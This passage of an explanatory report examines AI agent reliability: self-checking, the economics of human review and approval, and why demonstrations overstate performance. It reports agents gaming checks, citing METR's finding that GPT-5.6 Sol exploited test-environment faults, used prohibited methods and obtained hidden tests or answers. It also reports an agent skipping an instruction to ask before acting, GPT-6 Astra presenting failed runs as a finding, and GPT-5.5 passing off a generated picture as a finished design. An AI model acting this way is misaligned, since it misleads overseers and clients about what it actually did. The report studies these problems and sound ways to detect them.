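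A second call to the same model probably falls in between. A fresh call that sees only the request and the answer may catch an error that the original reasoning would have led the model to dismiss, but it shares the first call's training and many of its tendencies. The research group Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that models preferred their own output to better human work. Review can even make results worse overall, as ChatEval's discussions did on math problems.

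An agent's stated confidence is also a form of self-check. If that confidence doesn't distinguish correct results from incorrect ones, then t equals f and the formula reduces to p, however well calibrated the agent is.

A company can test whether self-checking works for its own tasks by having the model accept or reject a few hundred of the agent's past answers that people have already graded. It can then compare the share of right answers the model accepts with the share of wrong answers it accepts. If the two shares are close, the self-check adds cost without making the results much more reliable.

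### When agents learn to pass the check

The value of f depends on both the checker and the kind of wrong answers the agent produces, though the formula treats it as a fixed property of the checker. If an agent sees why the checker rejected its first answer, it can keep adjusting until something passes. It may end up with the right answer, or with a wrong one that the checker can't detect. Training that rewards a model for passing has the same effect across a huge number of attempts. If either process raised f from 0.05 to 0.3, the share of accepted answers that were right would fall from 89% to 58%, even with the same checker.

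METR (2026) encountered this problem when measuring GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. The model often exploited faults in the test environment or used methods that the task prohibited, and METR detected this more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. The model sometimes obtained information about hidden tests or the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated those runs, which made the model's capability hard to judge. METR adds that prompt wording can also affect how often a model behaves this way.

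Hiding the tests is not enough if the agent can reach them through the software it is working in, so the checker should run somewhere the agent cannot access. It also helps to keep a second set of tests that is never used for retries or training. If the agent passes the regular tests much more often than the reserved ones, it has probably learned to exploit gaps in the regular tests.

### Work that needs judgment

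Many jobs have no automatic test. Nobody can write a program that decides whether a research question is worth two years of work, and waiting two years to find out is too slow to guide an agent today. This affects training too, because much of the progress in programming and mathematics has come from reinforcement learning that rewards answers software can check.

METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had previously tested could solve. But on a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information mattered most. An agent that chooses the wrong measure can score very well on it and still produce nothing useful.

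Kinniment and colleagues included more work of this kind in METR's November 2026 update. In one task, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had earlier tested Claude Opus 5.5's conceptual reasoning with a set of rated arguments. Scoring arguments is a form of checking, so a model that does it badly is unlikely to judge its own arguments well.

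METR's staff judged the designs against their own needs, so other researchers might have found some of them useful. Models also appear to be improving at this work. METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing tests, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it. A design can presumably be competent and still not be one the staff would want to use.

Even the evidence of improvement comes mostly from tasks that are easy to check. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. It based this mainly on a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, which can be judged by timing the training, along with information from Anthropic. METR still thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development.

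### Do better models need less checking?

A good checker matters less when the agent is usually right. With t = 0.95, the formula gives these shares of right answers:

| Right on a single try | No checker | Weak checker (f = 0.3) | Good checker (f = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 58% | 89% |
| 60% | 60% | 83% | 97% |
| 90% | 90% | 97% | 99% |

An agent that is right 90% of the time and has a weak checker does as well as one that is right 60% of the time and has a good checker. Better models can therefore take on some work that is hard to check, even if nobody improves the checking. The progress on designing tests suggests this is already happening.

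Better models can also make work easier to check. OpenAI's model supplied many of its proofs in a form that software could verify, so mathematicians didn't have to read every line. OpenAI also says that flaws in evaluations are easier to detect now than they were a short time ago. A better model may find a test that accepts bad code, and a programmer can then fix the test.

But a company that wants to rely on a high p has to measure it, which requires some way of telling right results from wrong ones. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Scores on easily checked tasks are a poor substitute. OpenAI reported that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original set, and people disagree about how to interpret the gap.

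However, work that is hard to check is often just expensive to check. A company can pay experts to grade a random sample of an agent's reports, then let the agent write the rest without review. Showing a success rate of at least 99% would take 299 straight successes, as calculated earlier. If each review takes an hour, that is about seven and a half weeks of an expert's time, which could be worth paying for if the company needs 50,000 similar reports. The company would need a new sample after changing the model or the type of report.

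A company can't sample similar cases to check a decision it makes only once, such as which drug to develop or which research program to fund. The first clear evidence that the agent chose badly may come only after the company has spent the money.

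## When should an agent stop and ask a person?

A company can't test a one-off decision on similar cases, but it can have someone review the agent's choice before it spends any money. Reviews take time, and reviewers miss some errors. Whether a review is worthwhile depends on how often the agent is wrong, how many of its errors the reviewer catches, and how much those errors cost.

### What a review is worth

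Suppose an agent succeeds with probability p, a reviewer catches a share d of its errors, and each error that gets through costs L on average. Without review, the expected loss per task is (1 − p)L. The reviewer prevents a share d of that loss, so a review that costs c is worthwhile when

(1 − p) × d × L > c

Say the shop now sells expensive furniture, and a wrong refund costs it $500 on average. A review costs $20 in staff time and catches 80% of errors. If the agent is right 90% of the time, each review prevents an average loss of $40 (0.10 × 0.8 × $500), twice what it costs. If the agent is right 97% of the time, each review prevents an average loss of only $12, so the shop loses $8 per review. The shop breaks even on reviews when the agent is right 95% of the time.

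The loss depends heavily on whether the shop can undo the action. If staff can cancel a wrong refund the next morning with $50 of work, a review prevents only $4 of loss even at a 90% success rate. If the money cannot be recovered and the average loss is $5,000, review is worth its cost until the agent is right 99.5% of the time. So it makes sense for the same agent to issue store credit by itself but ask before it sends a bank transfer.

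Fatigue also affects whether a review is worth its cost. If a tired reviewer's d falls from 80% to 30%, a review prevents an average of $15 of loss at a 90% success rate, which no longer covers its cost. Reviews of the $5,000 transfers are still worth paying for, but the tired reviewer misses 70% of the errors. The shop would do better to give that person fewer cases.

Reviewers can also spoil correct results. If a reviewer wrongly overturns a share a of them and fixes every error they catch, review raises accuracy only when

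(1 − p) × d > p × a

With d at 80%, a reviewer can overturn up to 53% of correct results and still improve an agent that is right 60% of the time. The limit falls to about 9% for an agent that is right 90% of the time, and to about 2.5% for one that is right 97% of the time. A reviewer who improves an agent's results now can therefore make them worse once the agent becomes more accurate, even if the reviewer hasn't changed.

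### Asking only when unsure

The shop can choose to review only some requests. With the original figures, paying $20 for a review is worthwhile whenever the chance of error on that request exceeds 5%. An agent that stops only on such requests is using selective stopping, and it must be able to identify them.

Suppose two agents each handle 100 requests and get 90 right. The first is 99% confident about 80 of them and gets 79 right. It is 55% confident about the other 20 and gets 11 right. The second is 90% confident about all 100. Both are well calibrated, but only the first has good discrimination, because its confidence helps separate its successes from its failures.

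| Policy | Cost of reviews | Errors that get through | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | $0 | 10 | $5,000 |
| Review all 100 | $2,000 | 2 | $3,000 |
| Review the 20 that the first agent doubts | $400 | 2.8 | $1,800 |
| Review 20 of the second agent's at random | $400 | 8.4 | $4,600 |

Having an agent stop only on uncertain requests can save money even when reviewing every request would not. Suppose a better agent makes three errors in 100 requests, and two of them are among the ten requests it flags as uncertain. Reviewing those ten costs $200 and prevents $800 in losses, whereas reviewing all 100 would cost $2,000 and prevent $1,200.

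Poor calibration is much easier to fix than poor discrimination. If an agent reports 99% confidence on its good requests and 95% on its bad ones, the shop can look up how often the agent was right at each figure and set its cutoff between them. If the agent reports 90% every time, no cutoff can separate the good requests from the bad ones.

The Princeton results showed that discrimination is the weaker of the two in current agents. On GAIA, Rabanser and colleagues found that it was modestly worse on harder tasks, where a warning would be most useful. They also asked each agent for its confidence after it had finished, which would be too late to stop a bank transfer.

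A separate model can instead select the responses that a person should review. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes companies that use a language model to score each of the agent's responses. Experts review the low-scoring responses and a random sample of the high-scoring ones. The random sample lets a company estimate how many errors the scoring model misses.

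A shop can also require a person to review every refund above a set amount, however confident anyone is that the refund is right. If the agent is right 97% of the time and a wrong refund loses the whole amount, a $20 review is worth its cost on refunds above about $830.

### What companies do

Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams with agents in use or in pilot projects, and surveyed the builders of 86 such systems. In 68% of the surveyed systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and in 47% it took fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams used largely fixed workflows. For example, one AI agent for insurance always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews medical necessity, and identifies risks, in that order, though it decides how to do each part. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in an isolated environment with strict automatic checks.

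Human checking was the most common way to evaluate these agents, used by 74% of respondents, but only 31 people answered that question. The figure includes checks during development as well as on live work. Some teams limit what the agent can do so that a person always takes the final step. For example, one agent that investigates software failures can write bug reports but can't change the software.

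The teams mostly came from the researchers' professional networks. The data are from April to November 2025, so the percentages may have changed a lot since then. Pan and colleagues treat the results as evidence of how developers approach the problem, not as fixed estimates. A limit on steps is also a crude substitute for the review rule, because a payment, which can lose the shop money, counts the same as a database lookup, which can't.

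In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, users chose how closely to supervise the agent. Experienced users relied less on approvals and more on interruptions. The longest runs grew steadily, with no jumps when new models came out, which Anthropic takes as a sign that growing trust contributed in addition to better models. The longest runs then got somewhat shorter as the number of users doubled.

On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask a question more often than users interrupted it. These were the most common reasons for each:

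| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To add missing context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To get passwords or access | 12% | The user wanted to do the next step | 7% |
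| To get approval before acting | 11% | The requirements had changed | 5% |

Most of this contact was about information that one side had and the other lacked. Only about a ninth of the agent's stops were to get approval before an action. Anthropic doesn't know whether the agent stopped at the right moments, and some of its questions may have been unnecessary.

The company also had Claude classify about a million actions by its business customers' agents. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of them, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. If the second figure is right, requiring approval for every irreversible action would stop an agent about once in 125 actions on average. The rate would vary with the type of work. About half of the actions were in software engineering, and an agent that issues refunds all day would probably have to stop more often.

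People were involved in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none.

### A more cautious summer

Some companies have become less willing to let agents act alone, according to surveys by VentureBeat, a technology news site. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that in July 2026, 75% of organizations using autonomous agents either let agents make some changes to live software after automatic checks alone or were preparing to within a year. In August, that share was 56%, and the share that expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future had risen from 20% to 42%.

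The headline figure overstates companies' trust. In August, only 32% already allowed such changes, and only for specific low-risk agents or changes. The other 24% counted in that figure were still preparing.

The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them at organizations with autonomous agents. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about nine points, and these were VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to respond. Different people answered in July. Among executives with the final say on AI purchases, the share fell from 88% to 61%. The August group included more of these executives, but they were more permissive than average in July, so having more of them should have raised the overall August figure.

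The survey doesn't show why respondents became more cautious, but they had some reason to distrust automatic checks. Among those whose organizations test agents before release, 61% said at least one AI feature or agent had passed its tests and then failed in front of customers in the past year.

More companies expected to keep human approval, but they didn't seem to be planning for the extra work. In August, 30% of respondents said their reliability spending would grow most on human review, compared with 31% in July.

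### What the person adds

These surveys show how much people supervise agents, but not whether the supervision improves the results. The cleanest test would be to give the same task to an agent alone and to the same agent working with a person.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants, randomly assigned to use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6, had eight hours of active work to make a model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. This result shows how much a better model helps a person, but measuring the person's own contribution requires a comparison with runs in which the model works alone. The pilot also used a single task with an obvious measure of success, so it may understate the value of human judgment in less clear-cut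 work.

METR's earlier trials compared developers working with and without AI, so they also didn't test the agent alone. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why even that comparison stopped working. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and the time records were unreliable for those who ran several agents at once. A shop would have the same trouble with time records when estimating c for an employee who supervises four agents.

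The desktop computer tests described earlier come closer, although a language model played the person. Agents that could retry after a failure succeeded more consistently when the simulated user explained what had gone wrong than when they learned only that they had failed. The simulated user could consult the grader's checklist, so a real customer would probably help less. But the result fits Anthropic's list of reasons for stopping, since in both cases the person supplies something the agent couldn't work out alone.

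The value of a question can be estimated much like the value of a review. If the answer would raise the agent's chance of success from p₀ to p₁, asking is worthwhile when (p₁ − p₀) × L > c, where L is the loss from a failure and c is the cost of asking. Suppose a customer's request is ambiguous, the agent would guess right half the time, and a wrong guess costs $40. An answer that raises its chance of success to 95% is worth $18, far more than the cost of one short message.

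Asking a person only adds delay when no likely answer would change what the agent does next. For example, an agent doesn't need to ask permission to open an order record if staff will always agree. How much a delay matters also varies. Fifteen of the 20 systems that Pan and colleagues studied could work in the background, where waiting for an answer may do little harm. An agent that talks to customers by phone can't leave them on the line while it looks for a supervisor.

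### When approval becomes a formality

If the refund agent leaves 500 payments in a queue overnight and an employee approves them all in an hour, the employee spends about seven seconds on each. That is long enough to notice an absurd amount, but not to check whether the agent confirmed the customer's identity. Although the shop has a human approval step, d may be close to zero.

A high approval rate doesn't prove this is happening. If an agent is right 97% of the time, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of its refunds. The shop can measure d by queuing some refunds it knows are wrong, with the payments blocked, and counting how many the reviewer stops. Testing with 20 gives only a rough estimate. If the reviewer catches 16, the true rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%.

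The information a reviewer sees matters as much as how long they spend looking at it. In the expense claim described earlier, Claude Opus 4.6's final report gave the right date, but the saved bill still had the wrong one. A reviewer who relied on the report alone would have missed the error, however alert they were.

Anthropic argues that rules requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. It would rather ensure that people can see what an agent is doing and step in when it matters. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of times staff intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

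Anthropic sells the agent, so it has an interest in this conclusion, and improvements in the models could explain both trends. The argument is still persuasive for programming, where people can test code and discard it before anyone uses it. It is much weaker for a bank transfer, which is over before an observer can react. The shop should therefore require approval before irreversible actions and let staff monitor the rest. The software has to enforce this requirement, since an agent can skip an instruction to ask, as the best agent in CoworkerBench did when it offered the airtime.

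### How reliable is reliable enough?

Rabanser and colleagues propose that agents should have to be more reliable as they are given more autonomy. A company could, for instance, set minimum scores for consistency and safety that an agent must reach before it moves from a trial to real use, just as aircraft must be certified before they enter service. The researchers leave each company to decide what those minimum scores should be.

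The review rule can supply one of those numbers. Reviewing every case stops being worthwhile once the success rate passes 1 − c/(dL). With a $20 review that catches 80% of errors, the thresholds are:

| Average loss from an error | Success rate above which review costs more than it saves | Straight successes needed to show it |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 50% | 5 |
| $500 | 95% | 59 |
| $5,000 | 99.5% | 598 |
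| $50,000 | 99.95% | 5,990 |

The figures in the last column hold at 95% confidence only if the test cases resemble the real ones. For the largest losses, few companies could run enough tests to justify removing the reviewer.

The agent has the same authority in every row of this table, but the required success rate depends on the stakes. An agent that tags product photos unattended can be wrong quite often, while an assistant that drafts prescriptions has to be very good even if a doctor signs each one. Autonomy still matters, because more errors get through without a reviewer. But the proposal works better if the required success rate rises with expected harm rather than with autonomy alone.

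The thresholds also don't show whether the shop should use the agent at all. The 50% in the first row means only that a $20 review is a bad way to prevent a $50 loss. The shop still wouldn't want an agent that gets half of its small refunds wrong.

The natural comparison for that decision is with the person who would otherwise do the job. If clerks get 4% of refunds wrong and the agent gets 3% wrong, a shop that keeps using clerks because it requires 99.5% accuracy from the agent will make more mistakes. Yet only 39% of the teams surveyed in Pan and colleagues' study compared their agent with an alternative such as existing software or human workers, and 26% reported that no meaningful baseline existed. Hong (2026) tested six models on real work from Epoch AI, and none met the standard that the research group sets for its employees. That test is useful, but comparing the models with the employees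 also requires knowing how often the employees meet the standard.

Comparing error rates isn't enough, however, because some errors may cost more than others. Suppose the clerks' mistakes cost $500 each, or $20 per request on average. The agent makes the same $500 mistake on 2.9% of requests, but it also leaks customer data on one request in 1,000, and each leak costs $20,000. The agent makes fewer errors than the clerks, but its errors cost $34.50 per request on average.

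An agent's errors can also be more alike than those of a group of clerks. The script that left out the last day's orders did so on all 51 dates of that kind. A clerk with the same misunderstanding would get only their own cases wrong, and a colleague might notice. A shop that replaces ten clerks with one agent should allow for the chance that one mistake will affect every request of a certain type until someone finds it.

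Shops require a manager's signature on a new clerk's large refunds and drop that requirement once the clerk is experienced. An agent's refund limit can rise the same way as its track record grows, but that record applies only to one version of the agent. Pan and colleagues found that a newer model can break an agent that worked well, and some teams keep old models running for that reason. When the shop changes the model, the refund limit should return to its starting level.

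## Why do impressive demonstrations often fail to predict consistent performance?

A shop can build an agent's track record only by using the agent. Before that, the shop may have little evidence except a demonstration, such as a video of the agent finishing a job or a program the agent wrote. A demonstration can be genuine even if the agent usually fails.

### Showing the run that worked

Slay the Spire is a strategy card game that plays out differently on every run. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GPT-6.1 Sol won 20% of its runs at the hardest difficulty, while top human players win an estimated 85%.

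GPT-6.1 Sol wins 20% of its runs, so its pass@10, the chance of at least one win in ten runs, is about 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Someone who recorded all ten runs and posted only the best would very probably have a win to show. Viewers couldn't tell from that win whether the player wins 20% of the time or 85%.

| Success rate | At least one success in 1 run | In 10 runs | In 50 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 18% | 64% |
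| 20% | 20% | 89% | almost 100% |
| 85% | 85% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

If the player announces a single run in advance, the 85% player is about four times as likely to win it as the 20% player, so a win is useful evidence of skill. Over ten runs, the 85% player is only 1.1 times as likely to win at least once, so knowing that a player did so is hardly any evidence of skill.

This kind of selection can happen without anyone hiding anything. If 1,000 people each try an agent on an ambitious task that it completes 2% of the time, about 20 will get a result worth posting, and most of the other 980 will post nothing.

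### Other reasons a success can mislead

Suppose a company shows its refund agent handling a complicated exchange, and that was the agent's only run. Even so, the company may have picked a type of exchange that the agent always handles well. If so, the agent would succeed each time the demonstration was repeated, and only other types of request would reveal its weaknesses.

An employee may also have helped, for instance by restarting the agent when it got stuck or telling it which order to open. In that case, the result shows what the agent and the employee can do together, and the agent might do much worse alone.

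A demonstration's standard for success may be too low, as when automated tests passed code that maintainers would have rejected. A video might show a polite message and a refund confirmation without showing whether the money went to the right card.

Even if none of this happened, one success is weak evidence. At 95% confidence, one success in one attempt rules out only success rates below 5%. The company has to repeat the task to learn more.

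### Devin

*Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025), by the research company Answer.AI, describes the March 2024 launch of Devin, which the startup Cognition promoted as a fully autonomous software engineer. One video showed Devin completing a paid job from Upwork, a freelance marketplace, without human help. Only a select group of users could try Devin at first, so few outsiders could check what it did.

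A month later, the software developer Carl Brown objected that Devin hadn't done the advertised job and had itself made some of the errors it fixed. According to TweakTown's *World's 'first AI software engineer' fails 85% of its assigned tasks*, the person who posted the job then released a video supporting Brown's claim. That is a serious problem for the demonstration, since the client is the natural judge of whether a freelancer has done the work.

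Cognition had also said that Devin could resolve 13.86% of the problem reports in SWE-bench, about three times as many as earlier systems, which still meant that Devin failed on about six in every seven.

After Devin became generally available, Answer.AI spent a month testing it on 20 real tasks:

| Type of task | Succeeded | Inconclusive | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create a new project | 2 | 1 | 5 |
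| Do research | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Analyze existing code | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Change an existing project | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Devin succeeded at the team's first two tasks, copying data from a Notion database into Google Sheets and building a tool for tracking the positions of planets. If the team had stopped there, it would have reported a perfect record. But Devin succeeded at only three of the 20 tasks overall. If the tasks had been in random order, the chance of it succeeding at both of the first two would have been only 1.6%, so the team probably started with easier tasks.

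The team couldn't find any pattern that predicted which tasks would succeed. All three successes came from the 11 tasks that didn't involve existing code, but that would happen by chance about one time in seven. The 20 tasks were too few to establish a pattern, if there was one.

Failures also wasted time. Devin spent more than a day trying to put several applications into a single deployment on the hosting service Railway, which doesn't support that. In another case, a team member worked with Devin for several hours on a new feature, gave up, and wrote it alone in about 90 minutes.

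Devin succeeded on 15% of the tasks, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 38%. This is close to the SWE-bench score Cognition reported at launch. The match is partly luck because the tasks were different, but the score was a far better guide to Devin's performance on these tasks than the launch video.

A smaller trial had a similar result. In *Testing Devin* (2024), an engineer at Liquid AI gave Devin ten tasks on a chat application, at a cost of $212. Devin fully succeeded on only the simplest one and partly succeeded on another.

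Four months later, the same engineer considered Devin worth $500 a month. *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025) compares it to three to five interns per engineer, whose work the engineer still has to finish. Devin still failed when tasks became slightly more complex. It had become useful to someone who could supervise it, but the launch had promised much more autonomy.

### A web browser and a compiler

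In January 2026, Michael Truell, the chief executive of the coding startup Cursor, announced that a swarm of AI agents had built a web browser. He wrote that the browser "kind of works" and that the agents had run for a week without human intervention. The post got more than 6 million views, according to *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026).

*Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Willison, 2026) describes how Cursor organized its agents. Planning agents created tasks, other agents carried them out, and a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was complete. Hundreds of agents worked at the same time and wrote over a million lines of code.

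Willison also tried the browser. Conffab's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026), which reposts this part of the article, notes that Google's home page looked mostly correct, but the buttons had the wrong style, a huge plus icon floated near one of them, and the tab name was garbled.

In February, Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* described a similar project at Anthropic. A compiler translates a program's source code into instructions that a processor can run. Carlini had 16 agents, all using Claude Opus 4.6, write one from scratch. Their 100,000-line compiler could build the Linux 6.9 kernel, the core of an operating system, for three types of processor. The project took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost $20,000.

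Carlini didn't supervise the agents' individual steps, but *Link* (2026), a short post about the project, notes that he first had to design the tests, the working environment and the feedback that let the agents share one body of code. It also lists limitations that he couldn't fix, including a missing part for 16-bit code. InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) is therefore right to qualify the claim in its title.

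Outside experts could inspect the compiler's code. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who earlier worked on the compiler projects LLVM and Clang, reviewed it and was generally impressed.

The browser project showed that a large group of agents can keep adding to one program for a week and produce something that displays real web pages. It didn't produce a browser people could rely on, and Truell didn't claim it had. The compiler project established more by showing that agents with good tests can write a compiler that handles one of the world's largest software projects, for much less than a team of programmers would normally cost.

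Each project is a single success, so we can't tell from it how often another attempt would succeed. Both tasks also suited agents unusually well. Willison had called existing test suites for web standards a "cheat code" for building a browser, since agents can check their work against them. Programmers can also divide a browser or compiler into parts and discard a change that fails. A bank transfer has none of these advantages, so building a compiler successfully is weak evidence of how the same agents would handle payments.

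### Testing models on a research group's own work

Epoch AI avoids several of these problems by giving models the same work as its staff. In its October 2026 tests, six models each attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data center research and research design. Each model got about as much background as a new employee would, its own workspace, and one attempt at each task with no human help.

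In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), graders checked each model's work against a list of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. The score is the share of requirements met. The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. Epoch AI would reject or return work of this quality from an employee, so a score of 65% still means a failed task. Agents on *SaaS-Bench* similarly earned many points but finished almost no tasks.

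An AI agent's work can look better than it is. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. A reader who saw only the report might find it convincing.

Hong reported that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task in the November tests. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on Epoch AI's general index of benchmark results, but on the work tasks GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. A company choosing between them by the index alone would have missed this difference.

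Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks can be poor predictors of how well models perform at work because many contain only tasks that are easy to grade, and because developers sometimes train models for particular benchmarks. In their October tests, models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgment.

The size of the gap is very uncertain because such a test has few tasks. Suppose the difference between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points. With 11 tasks, the average difference then has a standard error of about 7.5 points, so if the measured gap is 17, the true gap could easily be 5 or 30. People also graded the work by hand, which can catch problems that an automatic test would miss, but their scores partly reflect Epoch AI's own preferences, such as its style of chart.

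Task selection can also make agents look worse. Before publishing the October results, Epoch AI removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try. Staff now partly automate that step in their daily work. If a test drops the tasks that models can do, it is less surprising that they fail all the rest. Faulty tests can also make agents look worse, as τ-bench's incorrect answer keys did.

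### Freelance work, from 2.5% to 41.3%

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on a larger set of paid work. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that it contains 240 projects from 358 freelancers, together worth $144,000. The projects include product designs, architectural plans, animations, audio and web applications. Human evaluators compare each agent's work with a professional's version. The score, called the automation rate, is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

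When *Remote Labor Index* introduced the test in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. The later scores come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, except the one in the last row, which comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

| Agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent in October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
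| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high effort (November 2026) | 41.3% | 99 |

In October 2025, anyone who had seen only the best agent's six successes would have greatly overestimated what it could do. Thirteen months later, work of that quality was no longer rare. The best score had doubled about every three months, although it can't do so for much longer. Other leading models were further behind, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both at about 21% in Anthropic's results.

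Better models don't necessarily explain the whole increase. For the tests of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, the Center for AI Safety used stronger scaffolds and gave each agent up to 24 hours per project. It also added a second agent that criticized the work until it approved it or the budget ran out. The budget was $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the others. A company that gives an agent less time and money should expect a lower success rate.

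The index also shows how much a lenient grader can inflate results. The researchers built an automated judge and adjusted it so that its overall pass rate for older models matched the human evaluators' 3.3%. Among newer models, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. For Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.3%.

In one architectural project, GPT-5.5 delivered a picture of a redesigned bathroom that would impress a client who saw nothing else. But it had made the picture with an image generator, and its actual 3D model was crude and malformed. A judge can discover this only by opening the 3D file and looking at the model, which current agents often can't do well.

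Success rates on this index didn't fall as projects took people longer, which suggests that an agent that does long, difficult work in a demonstration may still fail at shorter work. Agents could finish some digital art and coding in minutes that would take a person hours, but they couldn't do some jobs that a skilled professional finishes quickly, such as transcribing music.

The automation rate is an average over different projects, and it doesn't measure repeatability. A score of 41.3% could come from an agent like refund agent A or from one like B, which would succeed three times out of three on only 7% of the projects. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) add that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score wouldn't mean that agents could take over whole occupations.

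### What one success can prove

A demonstration is poor evidence of a success rate, but it can show that a task is possible. Before Carlini's project, someone could reasonably have doubted that a team of agents could write a compiler able to build Linux. The project's working compiler showed that they could, and later failures wouldn't change that. For some purposes, one success is also enough, as when a model finds a correct mathematical proof that it might not be able to find again.

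Demonstrations can also predict what will soon be routine. *Building a c compiler with a team of parallel claudes* (2026) quotes Carlini's comparison of Opus 4.6 with earlier models. Early versions of Opus 4 could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 wrote one that passed large sets of tests but still couldn't match what Opus 4.6 later achieved. This progression makes Opus 4.6's success look much less like a lucky run.

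Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) argues most explicitly for learning from such projects. In January 2026, its author, who works at METR, predicted that the best model would have a 50% time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. A month later, Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, and the browser and compiler were better than measured horizons seemed to allow. The author decided that the forecast was much too low and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by December.

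METR's later finding that GPT-6 Astra can do tasks that take people about a work week suggests that the author was right to raise the forecast. If that means a 40-hour horizon at a 50% success rate, it is well above the original 24 hours but well below 100 hours. The demonstrations were a good guide to the direction of progress but a less certain one to its size.

METR's set includes 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. According to the same article, Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time but only four reliably. A company that started depending on the agent for all 14 after seeing it solve each one once would have been wrong about ten of them.

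The gap can close quickly once an agent starts to succeed. Mantell and Stewart report that leading models struggled to win even one game of Slay the Spire at its basic difficulty, but six months later they won more than 90% of their runs. GPT-6 Astra won 98%. These win rates are better evidence of consistency than the freelance scores because they come from repeated runs of the same game. At the hardest difficulty, though, GPT-6 Astra won only 17%.

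In early January 2026, Willison predicted that someone would build a full web browser mostly with AI help by 2029. After Cursor's project, Willison (2026) raised the prediction, expecting a small team to build a browser of professional quality by 2029. It seems sensible to use a demonstration this way, to revise a forecast about later agents without assuming that today's agent is dependable. Even such forecasts call for some caution, because people tend to remember the demonstrations whose promise was fulfilled and forget the others.

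### What a demonstration should disclose

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) shared a video made by Claude Fable 5.2, along with the prompt, and stated that it was the model's first attempt, with no further feedback. This largely rules out the possibility that the video was picked from several attempts or made with undisclosed help. But the prompt asked for the most impressive thing the model could make, which left it free to choose something it does well. The video therefore doesn't show how often the model would satisfy a client who wanted something specific.

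Before anyone can infer a success rate from a demonstration, they need to know the following:

| What to disclose | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The number of attempts, including any that someone stopped early | One success in one attempt means something very different from one in 50 |
| When the tester decided how many attempts to make | A tester who stops after a lucky start will overstate the success rate |
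| How the tester chose the task, and which other tasks the agent tried | The result may apply only to a type of task that suits the agent |
| What people did before, during and after the run | The agent may depend on tests, hints or repairs that a user won't have |
| Who judged the result, and by what standard | A working program, a convincing picture and a satisfied client are different results |
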